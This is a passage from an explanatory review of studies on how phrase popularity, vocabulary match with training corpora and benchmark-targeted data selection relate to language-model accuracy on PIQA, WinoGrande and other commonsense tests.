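The pillow question shows how this differs from the 2022 measure. If each word counts as one token and the goal is left out, each ten-word answer has four runs of seven words. The first run in the tin can answer is "blow into a tin can and tie". Every run includes at least one word that differs between the answers. Suppose the runs in the trash bag answer, which is correct, have popularities of 9, 7, 6 and 2, and those in the tin can answer have 5, 4, 2 and 1. The averages are 6 and 3, so the relative difference is (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5. If the tin can answer were correct instead, the result would be (3 − 6)/3 = −1.

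Compared with the rest of the test, the high-popularity half therefore contains questions whose correct answer is made of phrases that are more common than those in the wrong one. The wording of the whole question may be common or rare. Dividing into deciles also limits the influence of any one extreme count, unlike the reciprocals in the 2022 formula.

On PIQA, accuracy was up to 20% higher in the high-popularity half than in the low-popularity half. If this figure is in percentage points, the difference is about ten times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Differences on grammar tests were small.

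### Why WinoGrande shows no gap

On WinoGrande the two halves had similar accuracy. Ruzzetti and colleagues say this is because working out what a pronoun or blank refers to depends partly on grammar, which seems to depend less on familiar phrases.

There are other possible reasons. WinoGrande's creators used an algorithm to remove questions that word associations could solve, and many of the remaining questions come in pairs with opposite answers, like the one about Robert and Samuel. A phrase that favours Robert in both sentences will help the models with one and hurt them with the other. The models also score 10 to 19 points above chance on WinoGrande, compared with 24 to 29 on PIQA, which leaves less accuracy for popularity to affect.

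The measure may be too coarse for this test, because popularity can't separate two options if both consist mostly of phrases that don't occur in the corpus. Among questions that OLMo 7B answered correctly at first but incorrectly after rewording, the average IPS of the original text was 2.7 on WinoGrande and 5.3 on PIQA. For the Pythia models, the WinoGrande average was below 2 on a scale that starts at 1. This suggests that many seven-token runs in WinoGrande fall in the lowest class, probably because they are missing from the corpus.

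*WinoWhat* used a different measure of overlap. For each WinoGrande validation question, it found the longest run of words that appears at least once in a pretraining corpus, and recorded the run's length and how often it occurs. Here too, neither showed a visible relationship with how strongly the model preferred the right answer. The study only inspected scatter plots, so it could have missed a weak relationship.

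An older result is in the opposite direction. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (Emami, Trischler and colleagues, 2020) searched the pretraining text of BERT and RoBERTa for sentences containing both of a question's main verb phrases, in the same order and at most ten tokens apart. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", a match is any sentence in which someone "couldn't lift" something that "was so heavy". This comes closer to testing whether the training text describes a similar situation. On WinoGrande, BERT scored 59.1% on questions with a match and 53.7% on the rest, and RoBERTa scored 55.8% and 50.6%.

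Emami and colleagues mark these differences of about 5 points as statistically significant, but a standard two-proportion test on their numbers gives p-values of about 0.14 and 0.11, so chance could explain either difference. Both models were also close to guessing on WinoGrande overall, which makes them poorly suited to testing whether vocabulary overlap affects accuracy.

### Common because it is true

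The gap on PIQA is real, but it could arise whether the models rely on familiar phrases or on knowledge. People write down and repeat instructions that work, while hardly anyone recommends blowing into a tin can to make a pillow, so a true answer may be common in text because it is true. A model that learned from those instructions how bags and cans behave would also tend to do better where the corpus covers the subject well.

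The questions in the low-popularity half could also simply be harder. Their correct answers are relatively unusual, such as an improvised use of a household object, and people might find these questions harder too. Ruzzetti and colleagues do not report human accuracy for the two halves.

They also do not report how often the more popular option is correct. A program that always chose the option with the higher IPS would measure this. If it scored well above 50% on PIQA, phrase frequency would help predict which solutions work, and a model would have a fairly good reason to rely on it. If it scored 50%, popularity would not help identify the correct option, and the gap would be stronger evidence of a bias towards familiar text.

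### Replacing words with synonyms

Changing the words while keeping the meaning separates wording from truth more directly. Ruzzetti and colleagues replaced nouns and verbs in the test questions, except names and auxiliary verbs. A language model chose the sense in the WordNet dictionary that fitted each word in its sentence. A program then picked a random synonym listed for that sense and restored the ending, such as a plural or past tense. In one PIQA question, bottle tops "to use for crafts" became bottle tops "to utilise for crafts". The synonyms are generally rarer in both corpora than the words they replace.

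A model that relied only on meaning should give the same answers as before, but all four models lost accuracy. The last two columns show each model's loss as a share of how far its original accuracy exceeded the 50% expected from guessing.

| Model | PIQA, original | PIQA, synonyms | WinoGrande, original | WinoGrande, synonyms | Share lost, PIQA | Share lost, WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
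| OLMo 1B | 74.9% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 56.8% | 53% | 41% |
| OLMo 7B | 79.2% | 64.6% | 69.1% | 62.3% | 50% | 36% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 74.0% | 62.0% | 60.1% | 54.5% | 50% | 56% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75.2% | 62.6% | 60.7% | 56.4% | 50% | 41% |

OLMo 7B's accuracy on PIQA fell by 14.6 points, half of its advantage over guessing. Replacing only the nouns lowered it by 11.8 points, and replacing only the verbs lowered it by 5.9. On COPA, where the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event, its accuracy fell from 85% to 65%.

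On WinoGrande, the models had little accuracy above chance to lose, and they lost between 36% and 56% of it. Ruzzetti and colleagues describe WinoGrande as much less affected, which is correct in raw points. As a share of accuracy above chance, the contrast with PIQA is smaller, and for Pythia 2.8B it is reversed.

### Whether the new sentences are still good questions

The synonym test assumes that people would find the changed questions as easy as the originals. Some of the paper's examples make this doubtful. "The woman was arrested. She committed assault" became "The woman was collared. She perpetrated assault". The new sentences mean the same thing but sound odd, and a question full of such words could be harder for people as well.

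To check whether the changed sentences kept their meaning, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to compare the original and changed versions of 50 sentences from each test. It rated about 95% as having the same meaning (94% for PIQA). But they had instructed it not to count unusual words against a sentence and to answer "same" in such cases, so the check could not detect odd wording. A version of the same model had also chosen the word senses, so the judge may share some of the mistakes it was meant to find.

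People have judged word substitutions more harshly in studies of adversarial attacks, where researchers swap words to make a model fail. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), readers rated the clarity of the altered texts at 2.60 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.44 for the originals. The lowest rating, 2.26, went to PWWS, a method that takes synonyms from WordNet. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that people tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning. According to *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), four widely used methods produce many replacements that are ungrammatical or change the meaning, and methods based on WordNet often ignore which sense of a word applies.

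These figures are probably too pessimistic for the PIQA test. An attack searches for the most damaging replacements, whereas Ruzzetti and colleagues selected a word sense first and then chose replacements at random. *Double Perturbation* (2021) found that 85% of ordinary examples kept their meaning after a synonym replacement, as did 71% of examples constructed to be vulnerable. However, it checked only whether readers still judged the text as positive or negative, as before, which is easier to preserve than the details of a physical procedure.

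Lost meaning alone is unlikely to account for OLMo 7B's drop of 14.6 points on PIQA. If the model had to guess at unanswerable questions and answered the rest as well as before, then by a rough calculation half of all the questions would have to be unanswerable for its accuracy to fall to 64.6%. The Llama check suggests that the figure is 6%, which would lower accuracy by less than 2 points. Odd wording could still add to the drop without making any question impossible.

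The grammar tests also give a reason to suspect the replacement procedure. In one, a model must prefer "Vanessa did explore that museum" to a version with the wrong determiner, such as "those". Replacing "museum" with a synonym should not affect this choice, but OLMo 7B's accuracy fell from 95% to 83% on that test, and from 90% to 76% on a test of subject-verb agreement, nearly as large a drop as on PIQA. The models may be worse at grammar with rare words. But the procedure may also have produced wrong plurals or nouns that do not match the determiner, in which case the PIQA questions would contain the same errors.

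PIQA poses a further difficulty because its two answers often differ by only a word or two. The paper does not state whether a word that appears in both answers always received the same replacement. If it did not, the random choice of synonyms could decide the answer. In the pillow example, a synonym that made "blow" ten times less probable in the trash bag sentence alone would outweigh that sentence's eightfold lead. The model would then answer wrongly even if it had learned that people tie bags and not cans.

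### Human readers and newer models

*The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compares how language models and people answered altered versions of 285 questions from the Winograd Schema Challenge, the small hand-written test on which WinoGrande is modelled. The researchers altered the questions in seven ways, including changing the tense or number, inserting a clause, and replacing names with other names and nouns with synonyms. Three crowdworkers answered each question.

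On average, people lost about as much accuracy on the changed questions as the models did, so a fall in accuracy after rewording does not by itself show that a model lacks understanding. But the models changed their answers much more often than people did. They were least stable when single words changed, whereas people had more trouble with inserted clauses and the passive voice. This supports the idea that models are unusually sensitive to word choice, although the models in that study date from 2018 and 2019.

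Newer models are still sensitive to word choice. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. They replaced words with synonyms that a large language model chose to fit the context, instead of drawing synonyms at random from a dictionary. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points on average, compared with 1.6 points when they rearranged the sentences but kept the words. GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 8.8.

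But some of those replacements are unfair. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong answer "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The originals are names of theories, and a student who knew the theories might not recognise the reworded names either. Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU. This must be partly because the smallest models already scored near or below chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

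*WinoWhat* rewrote whole WinoGrande sentences so that the blank came at the end. The largest Llama 2 model's accuracy fell from 78% to 70%, and the other models also did worse. But moving the blank also changed the scoring method. The program scored the words after the blank in the original sentences and the name or noun in the blank in the rewritten ones. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which change caused the drop.

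### Whether rarity caused the loss

Even if the changed PIQA questions were good, the loss of accuracy would not show that rarity was the cause. As evidence that it was, Ruzzetti and colleagues use the questions that a model answered correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. For OLMo 7B on PIQA, the average IPS of these questions fell from 5.3 to 2.5. But the synonyms make nearly all of the questions less popular, so the average for this group should fall whatever caused the errors. The paper does not give the figure for questions that the model continued to answer correctly. A much smaller fall among those would be evidence that popularity matters.

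The random choice of synonyms would also allow a better test of whether word frequency affects accuracy. The synonyms are usually rarer than the original word, but their frequencies vary widely, and some are probably as common. If accuracy dropped only with rare synonyms, frequency would be the likely cause. If it dropped equally with common ones, the cause would be something else, such as a poor fit with the rest of the sentence.

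### Popularity and memorisation

A model could also do well on popular phrases because it had memorised the test questions. Ruzzetti and colleagues gave each model the first half of a question and checked whether it reproduced the second half word for word and what probability it assigned to it. They also measured how well the model predicted the full text, and whether it predicted the original better than slightly altered versions. They then used these measures to predict which questions the model would answer correctly. The predictions were about as good as assuming every answer was correct, so they concluded that memorisation does not explain accuracy.

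The comparison is too crude to fully support that conclusion. When a model answers 79% of the questions correctly, a weak clue rarely makes "incorrect" the better prediction, so the clue looks worthless. A fairer test is how often a correctly answered question gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than an incorrectly answered one, where 50% means no information. On PIQA, the measures other than exact reproduction scored between 52% and 59%, which is weak but mostly above chance.

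The analysis also seems to contain an error. When the researchers split the PIQA questions by these measures, accuracy in the two halves averages 79.2% for every model. This is OLMo 7B's score, whereas Pythia 2.8B, for instance, scored 74.0%. The averages for WinoGrande, COPA and a fourth test also match OLMo 7B's scores. Ruzzetti and colleagues appear to have paired the other three models' memorisation scores with OLMo 7B's answers. If so, only the OLMo 7B results are usable. On PIQA these range from 57% to 58%, except for exact reproduction, which gave no information. Exact copying is probably too rare to explain the popularity gap, but weaker forms of memorisation could still explain it.

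### How both PIQA results can be right

| | Zhang and colleagues | Ruzzetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Artificial questions from a knowledge graph | The Pile or Dolma |
| Unit | Single token | Run of seven tokens |
| Treatment of the answers | All candidates pooled | Correct compared with wrong |
| Groups | Quartiles | Halves |
| Models | RoBERTa and T5 | OLMo and Pythia |
| Result on PIQA | No clear relationship | Difference of up to 20% |

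The most important difference is probably the treatment of the answers. Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" on every PIQA question would not change the 2022 measure, because it pools the tokens of both answers, but it would reverse the sign of each question's relative popularity. If a model always preferred the more familiar answer, its gains on some questions and losses on others could cancel out within a quartile of the 2022 study. The same model would show a very large gap between the halves in the 2026 study.

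The choice of unit works in the same direction. Single tokens contain little information about whether a solution is plausible, since "tin", "can" and "tie" are all ordinary words. A run of seven tokens shows whether people write about tying cans, so it captures more of the model's familiarity with a phrase and more of the knowledge the question is meant to test. Kim and colleagues also use single words, but they compare a whole corpus with a whole benchmark, so their results do not settle what happens from question to question.

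The training text matters because adaptation adds only a small amount to the text a model was pretrained on. RoBERTa learned most of its vocabulary in pretraining, and a word that is rare in the artificial questions may have been common in the pretraining corpus. The 2022 result shows at most that the frequency of tokens in the adaptation data made little difference to the gain from adaptation. It does not show whether the vocabulary of the pretraining corpus affected the unadapted model's accuracy.

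## Vocabulary match between a whole corpus and a test

Kim and colleagues compared whole corpora rather than individual PIQA questions. They counted how often a test's words occur in each of several corpora, trained the same kind of model on each, and checked whether the corpus with the better match gave the higher score. They then selected training documents to improve the match and measured the change in accuracy. Better matches went with higher scores in both experiments. It is less clear how much of this is due to the words themselves, because a corpus that uses a test's words more often usually also contains more text about the test's subject.

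### Unigram cross-entropy

The measure in this work is unigram cross-entropy (UCE). "Unigram" means that it counts single words and ignores their order. Let Q(w) be the share of a test's running text made up by the word w, and P(w) the same word's share of the corpus. Then

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w), summed over every word in the test.

The measure weights each word's rarity in the corpus by how often the word appears in the test, then adds up the weighted values. The total is in bits, and a lower total means a closer match.

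Suppose a test uses only two words, equally often. In corpus A, their frequencies are 0.01 and 0.001, which give 6.6 and 10.0 bits, or 8.3 on average. In corpus B, both have a frequency of 0.004, which gives 8.0 bits. Corpus B has the lower average, so it is the better match, even though the two words make up 1.1% of corpus A and only 0.8% of corpus B. This happens because the measure is logarithmic: compared with corpus B, the rarer word in corpus A adds 2.0 bits, while the more common word removes only 1.3.

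The formula can be split into two parts:

UCE(Q, P) = H(Q) + D(Q‖P).

H(Q) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ Q(w) is the entropy of the test's own word frequencies. It is large when the test's text is spread over many different words, and no corpus can have a UCE below it. D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w)/P(w)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount that the mismatch between test and corpus adds to the UCE. In the example, H(Q) is 1 bit, so the divergence is 7.3 bits for corpus A and 7.0 for corpus B.

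For a given test, H(Q) does not depend on the corpus, so any difference in UCE between two corpora is a difference in divergence. Comparing UCE between tests makes little sense because their entropies differ by up to 1.86 bits.

The differences between real corpora are small. For PIQA, the UCE is 11.39 bits with C4, an older general web corpus, and 11.62 bits with FineWeb-Edu, a newer web corpus filtered for educational content. These values correspond to average word frequencies (weighted geometric means) of about one in 2,700 words of C4 and one in 3,150 words of FineWeb-Edu for the words in PIQA.

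Whether a corpus contains a word at all is much less informative. With 60 billion tokens from each corpus, the corpus contained the words that make up at least 99.8% of the running text of every test. The counts beside this figure (8.3 million for HellaSwag) must include repeated words, although the paper calls it a share of the vocabulary. Counting each distinct word once gives a share between 94% and 96% in a smaller sample. The missing words are so rare in the tests that they add less than 0.02 bits to the UCE.

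Like the 2022 measure, UCE pools correct and wrong answers, so there is no obvious reason why a better match over a whole test would favour the correct ones. It could still raise accuracy by giving the model more training on the test's words, including which other words they occur with. This effect would be hard to distinguish from learning about the subject.

### Four corpora and ten tests

Kim and colleagues trained models with 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters on 8.5, 26 and 60 billion tokens respectively. They used the same training recipe for C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another recent filtered web corpus. A fourth corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens, so they used it only for the smallest model.

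The ten tests were HellaSwag, its predecessor SWAG, PIQA, SocialIQA, MMLU, LAMBADA and four sets of science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ and OpenBookQA). In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. The table shows UCE and accuracy for the largest model on six of the tests.

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 11.19 bits, 73.7% | 11.55 bits, 70.2% | 11.65 bits, 60.8% |
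| SciQ | 11.47 bits, 90.8% | 11.86 bits, 89.7% | 12.03 bits, 83.9% |
| HellaSwag | 11.21 bits, 46.6% | 11.06 bits, 48.5% | 11.04 bits, 49.0% |
| PIQA | 11.62 bits, 75.1% | 11.49 bits, 75.9% | 11.39 bits, 76.3% |
| SocialIQA | 11.62 bits, 42.0% | 11.16 bits, 42.7% | 11.32 bits, 42.3% |
| SWAG | 11.41 bits, 49.4% | 11.10 bits, 52.8% | 11.24 bits, 50.9% |

On all ten tests, ranking these three corpora by UCE gives the same order as ranking them by score. One general ranking of corpus quality could not match the order on every test, because FineWeb-Edu is the best corpus for the science tests and the worst for HellaSwag and PIQA.

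Ten matches out of ten is weaker evidence than ten independent matches would be, because the corpora fall into only three different orders across the tests. They have one order on the four science tests and MMLU, another on HellaSwag and PIQA, and a third on the other three tests. Three corpora can be ordered in six ways, so guessing three independent orders correctly would happen about once in 216 attempts, which means the matches are still unlikely to be luck.

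Some of the differences in accuracy are also very small. C4 leads DCLM on PIQA by about seven questions. That lead is probably real, because C4 also led at the two smaller model sizes, and at the smallest size it led with each of five random subsets.

OpenWebText is one exception, on SWAG, although the paper reports that the match holds on every benchmark. Its UCE for SWAG is slightly lower than C4's (11.23 bits against 11.24), but the model trained on it scored a point lower than the model trained on C4.

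Across 16 runs of the smallest model, UCE accounts for 93% of the variation in accuracy on ARC-Easy and 81% on PIQA. But random subsets of the same corpus have almost the same UCE and accuracy, so the 16 runs provide little more information than four would.

UCE also predicts the order of the scores much better than the size of the gaps between them. On ARC-Easy, DCLM's UCE is only 0.10 bits lower than C4's, yet the model trained on it scored 9.4 points higher. FineWeb-Edu's UCE is a further 0.35 bits lower, but its lead over DCLM is only 3.5 points. Something besides single-word frequencies must affect these results. The amount of useful science text is an obvious candidate, since pages that explain science contain both the words used in science questions and the facts needed to answer them.

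UCE reproduced the order on all nine tests other than LAMBADA. A version of UCE based on pairs of words reproduced seven of the nine orders, as did two other measures of word match. A similarity score that gives extra weight to words found in few documents reproduced only one.

### Selecting documents for their words

To change the match within a single corpus, Kim and colleagues calculated how much the corpus's UCE would rise or fall if they removed each document. They kept the 20% of documents whose removal would do the most harm to the match. For a document that is a tiny part of the corpus, the rise in UCE from removing it is roughly proportional to

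Σ n(w) × [Q(w)/P(w) − 1],

where n(w) is the number of times the document uses the word w and the sum covers the words that occur in the tests. A word three times as common in the tests as in the corpus adds 2 for every occurrence. A word half as common in the tests subtracts 0.5.

The target was the combined text of seven tests: the four science tests, HellaSwag, PIQA and SWAG. HellaSwag and SWAG supply 84% of its words. The target did not include LAMBADA, CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA or BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage). The researchers trained models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens of the selected text, and compared them with models trained on a random 20% of documents from the same corpus. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

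| Corpus and model size | Targeted tests, random | Targeted tests, selected | Gain in points | Other tests, random | Other tests, selected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 1.34 billion | 58.9% | 62.5% | 3.6 | 46.6% | 46.2% | −0.4 |
| DCLM, 3.33 billion | 63.0% | 66.3% | 3.3 | 48.8% | 49.6% | 0.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.34 billion | 59.1% | 61.9% | 2.7 | 42.6% | 43.4% | 0.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 3.33 billion | 62.8% | 64.6% | 1.8 | 44.9% | 45.6% | 0.8 |

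Scores improved on all seven targeted tests in all four cases. HellaSwag, which makes up half of the target's words, improved the most, by 5 to 6 points, and PIQA improved by 2 to 4. These gains are large for a method that only counts words. On DCLM, the smaller model trained on selected data scored almost as high as a model two and a half times its size trained on the random sample.

Accuracy also rose steadily as selection became stricter. The researchers trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on the best 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of each corpus. A straight-line fit gives a gain of about 14 points per bit of reduction in UCE for DCLM and 8 for FineWeb-Edu. The strictest selection lowered UCE by only about 0.3 or 0.4 bits, so the observed gains were much smaller than 14 points. On FineWeb-Edu, 2.0 of the 2.7 points gained came from dropping the worst fifth of documents, so the main benefit there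 may have been removing unsuitable text.

#### Gains on the other tests

The small average gain on the untargeted tests suggests that selection helps only on the tests it targets, but the individual results support this less clearly. CommonsenseQA scores were between 19% and 22% with either kind of training data. Guessing gives 20%, so these scores don't show whether selection helps on that test. SocialIQA scores rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points. BoolQ scores fell by 4 points in one case and changed by about half a point in the others.

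The LAMBADA score rose by 2.0 to 3.7 points, about as much as the average for the targeted tests, possibly because the selected documents are longer. The selected fifth of DCLM contains about 46% more tokens than the random fifth, and longer documents may give a model more practice at using a long passage to predict its last word. The match with LAMBADA's vocabulary may also have improved. The UCE of the four untargeted tests together changed little, but BoolQ and SocialIQA supply 81% of the words in that group, so the combined figure could miss a change in LAMBADA.

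Changing the target gives a better test of whether the gains are specific to the target tests. When Kim and colleagues selected documents for BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA instead, the larger models scored 1.7 points below the random control on the original seven tests. Selecting for those seven had raised their scores by 3.3 points on DCLM and 1.8 on FineWeb-Edu. A general improvement in text quality cannot explain this reversal. The choice of target made little difference to BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA, which gained 1.2 and 1.9 points when they were the target and 1.0 and 1.3 when the other seven were.

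#### Removing contaminated documents

Selecting documents that resemble a test could also pick up copies of its questions. To check this, the researchers removed every DCLM document (0.13% of the corpus) that shared 13 consecutive words with any of the benchmarks. They then repeated the selection and retrained the smaller model. The gain over the random control was 3.40 points, compared with 4.13 in the original run with the same random seed.

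Most of the gain therefore does not depend on such passages. The 0.7-point difference could be noise, since each figure comes from comparing single training runs and more than half of the change came from a higher score for the random control. The check would miss paraphrased questions.

The target word frequencies came from all of the tests' published questions, including the test questions. Recalculating them from the training questions alone hardly changed how much closer the selected text was to the target, as expected if the training and test questions use much the same vocabulary.

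### Words, topics and genres

Selecting documents by their words also selects them by topic and genre. A document that often uses "tie", "bag", "fill" and "rubber" is more likely to be a set of craft instructions than a court judgment. If a model trained on many such documents does better on PIQA, it may have become more familiar with the test's wording, or it may have learned more about making things.

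A comparison with two other selection methods helps a little. Data selection with importance resampling (DSIR) counts single words and pairs of adjacent words. It scores a document by how much more typical these are of the target than of the corpus, and adds some randomness to the choice. Benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) uses a neural network to turn documents and test questions into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It favours documents that are close in meaning to at least one question, even if they use different words. The table shows results for the smaller model on DCLM, with the same seven tests as the target.

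| Selection method | UCE for targeted tests | Accuracy, targeted tests | Accuracy, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.17 bits | 58.9% | 46.6% |
| DSIR | 11.08 bits | 59.9% | 43.8% |
| BETR | 11.08 bits | 63.0% | 41.4% |
| UCE | 10.92 bits | 62.5% | 46.2% |

DSIR and BETR improved the word match by the same amount, but BETR raised targeted accuracy by about 4 points and DSIR by only 1. BETR also scored slightly higher than selection by UCE, although it reduced UCE only about a third as much. In the other three cases, BETR scored 0.7 to 1.5 points lower than selection by UCE.

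A filter based on runs of three words gave a similar result. It lowered UCE by 0.18 bits, compared with 0.27 for the single-word filter under the same measurement, yet both models scored 62.39% on the targeted tests. If single-word frequencies had caused the gains, the filter that lowered UCE more should have produced a larger gain. These results fit better with the idea that all three filters find documents with a suitable topic or style, and that UCE is one way to recognise them.

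DSIR seems to have done poorly mainly because it tends to choose short documents. It adds up a score for every word and word pair in a document, and these scores are negative on average, so longer documents tend to get lower totals. When Kim and colleagues divided each document's score by its number of words and pairs, DSIR came within a point of selection by UCE on the targeted tests in all four cases.

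Separating the effect of wording from that of content would require changing one while keeping the other fixed. For example, researchers could rewrite the selected documents with different vocabulary and train on both versions. The paper suggests a similar approach for future work, which is to paraphrase the test questions. The synonym experiments on PIQA are a rough version of this.

### Training data chosen to match a test

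BETR comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a larger study by Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) of what happens when developers openly choose training data to suit their benchmarks. They trained more than 500 models. They compared a sample of 10 million web documents with the training questions of ten tests, and scored each document by its best match with any one question. They then trained a fast classifier to predict which documents would score in the top tenth, so that they could filter the whole corpus.

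Models trained on the selected data reached the same average accuracy on the ten tests with 35% to 55% of the computing power that existing filtering methods needed. The table shows how the choice of target affects accuracy when documents are selected for a single test. The models in it have 7 billion parameters and were trained on 140 billion tokens.

| Target of selection | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | MMLU |
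|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5% | 82.0% | 69.0% | 28.7% |
| PIQA | 60.5% | 82.6% | 66.8% | 27.0% |
| WinoGrande | 59.8% | 81.1% | 72.2% | 27.7% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 74.1% | 69.7% | 53.0% |
| All ten tests | 59.9% | 81.3% | 71.0% | 48.9% |

The score on each of these tests is highest when the training documents are chosen for that test. A model trained on documents chosen for PIQA does barely better than guessing on MMLU. Training on documents chosen for MMLU lowers the PIQA score by more than 8 points. HellaSwag and PIQA benefit from much the same documents, perhaps because both involve practical instructions.

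Compared with unfiltered data, selection reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 9.5 on PIQA but only 1.8 on WinoGrande. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents. This may be true of instructions for household tasks, but clues to what a pronoun or blank refers to occur in all kinds of text. WinoGrande also gained least from adaptation with knowledge graphs, and showed no popularity gap in the study by Ruzzetti and colleagues.

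Copies of test questions do not seem to explain BETR's gains. Choosing documents by their similarity to the test questions gave an average score of 62.4%, compared with 62.3% when using the training questions. Leaving in documents that overlapped with the tests raised the score by only 0.2 points.

The gains came with losses on other tests. With 1.4 trillion training tokens, a model with data selected for the ten tests scored 66.5% on them, compared with 64.8% for a model with standard filtering. On 39 other tests, it scored 44.2%, compared with 46.3%. When the researchers instead selected data for those 39 tests, the resulting model scored 65.0% on the original ten, about level with standard filtering, so the broader set of targets avoided most of the loss.

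Larger models also need less selection. The best results came from keeping the top 3% of the text when training used 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and about 30% when it used 10²³. A large model trained for a long time can apparently learn enough from a wider mixture, so a close match matters less.

Developers still select data this way. *OPUS* (2026) guides selection throughout training with documents that resemble benchmark validation questions. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) uses Wikipedia as the target and reserves HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande for evaluation. Higher scores under the second approach are easier to interpret as general improvement because it doesn't select documents for their resemblance to the tests.

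### Where the measure stops working

UCE ignores word order, so it should not predict performance on tests that depend on grammar, and it did not on BLiMP, where the model must prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. DCLM had the best word match but the worst score, 61.0% compared with 80.5% for C4 and 80.9% for FineWeb-Edu. On MathQA, a test of arithmetic word problems, the three corpora had nearly the same UCE and all the models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. We can't tell from this result whether word match would matter for a model able to do the arithmetic.

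The accuracy results also come almost entirely from base models with at most 3.36 billion parameters, and the study has no controlled test of whether the effect remains after instruction tuning. In one larger trial, Kim and colleagues continued training a 30-billion-parameter model with web text selected by UCE. After 200 billion tokens it scored 74.3% on MMLU, compared with 75.6% for the same model after 2 trillion tokens of the usual mixture. But they did not train a version on 200 billion tokens of unselected text, so UCE may have little to do with why the model needed fewer tokens to reach a similar score.

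The study's original title, *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, suggests that these tests require little beyond what the training text contains. The current version makes the weaker claim that zero-shot scores partly reflect word match, alongside the abilities the tests are meant to measure. This claim fits the evidence better because UCE can rank corpora for a given test, but no UCE value marks the point at which a test becomes unlike the training data. A question can also combine very common words in a way that no document does.

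Selecting documents by UCE changed accuracy on the targeted tests by 1.8 to 3.6 points, which is 5% to 12% of the above-chance accuracy of models trained on random documents. The full effect of vocabulary could be larger, because a random sample of web text already matches these tests fairly well. It could also be smaller, if much of the gain came from the topics of the selected documents.

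## Similarity between the candidate answers

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the PIQA questions by answer similarity. RoBERTa does much better when the two answers share most of their words, and adaptation helps it most when they do not. They attribute this to the artificial questions, whose candidates have no words in common. The pattern could also come from how likelihood scoring works, or from the easier questions having little room for improvement.

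### Counting shared tokens

If A and B are the sets of distinct tokens in two candidate answers to a question q, the Jaccard similarity defined earlier is

AS(q) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

It runs from 0, for answers with no token in common, to 1, for answers made of the same tokens.

One PIQA question from Bisk and colleagues is about making a hard-shelled taco. The first answer is to put seasoned beef, cheese, and lettuce "onto the hard shell", and the second has "into" instead of "onto". If each word counts as one token, each answer has ten distinct words. They share nine of the eleven distinct words used in total, so their similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. An artificial question on Zhang and colleagues' conference poster asks where you are likely to find a wound, and the options are "mental ward", "Asian restaurant" and "patient". No two options share a word, so every pair has a similarity of 0.

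Longer answers rarely score 0, even if they describe unrelated methods. In another PIQA question, the goal is to add feet to a coaster. One answer is to glue on four slices of a glue stick, and the other is to fix a board underneath with zip ties and a glue gun. The full answers share six words out of twenty ("a", "and", "the", "with", "coaster" and "glue"), so their similarity is 0.30. The measure also ignores word order, so "put the lid on the pan" and "put the pan on the lid" have a similarity of 1.

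The formula compares two answers, so it works for PIQA, where each question has two. CommonsenseQA questions have five options and therefore ten pairs, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they would combine the scores for those pairs.

### Similar wording and similar meaning

"Hot" and "cold" are closely related in meaning but have a similarity of 0. Researchers usually measure closeness in meaning with a neural network, as BETR does for documents.

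*CHARM* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which models answer questions while playing a character. The paper compares the fifth of questions whose distractors were closest in meaning to the correct answer with the fifth whose distractors were furthest from it. All six models scored lower on the closest fifth, by between 1.8 and 16.3 points. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 76.0% on the closest fifth and 80.4% on the furthest.

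On PIQA, accuracy is higher when the answers are similar, so the two results are in opposite directions. The difference between wording and meaning may not be the reason. *CHARM* produced some of its distractors by making small edits to the correct answer, such as changing "Mr. Shaibel, the custodian at the orphanage" to "Mr. Shaibel, the librarian at the orphanage". That pair has a word similarity of 0.71, so distractors with a close meaning probably often had similar wording too. However, the models in that test had all five options in the prompt and gave the number of their choice, while RoBERTa scored each PIQA answer separately. This difference in procedure may determine whether similar wording helps or hurts accuracy.

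### Answers that recur in the training data

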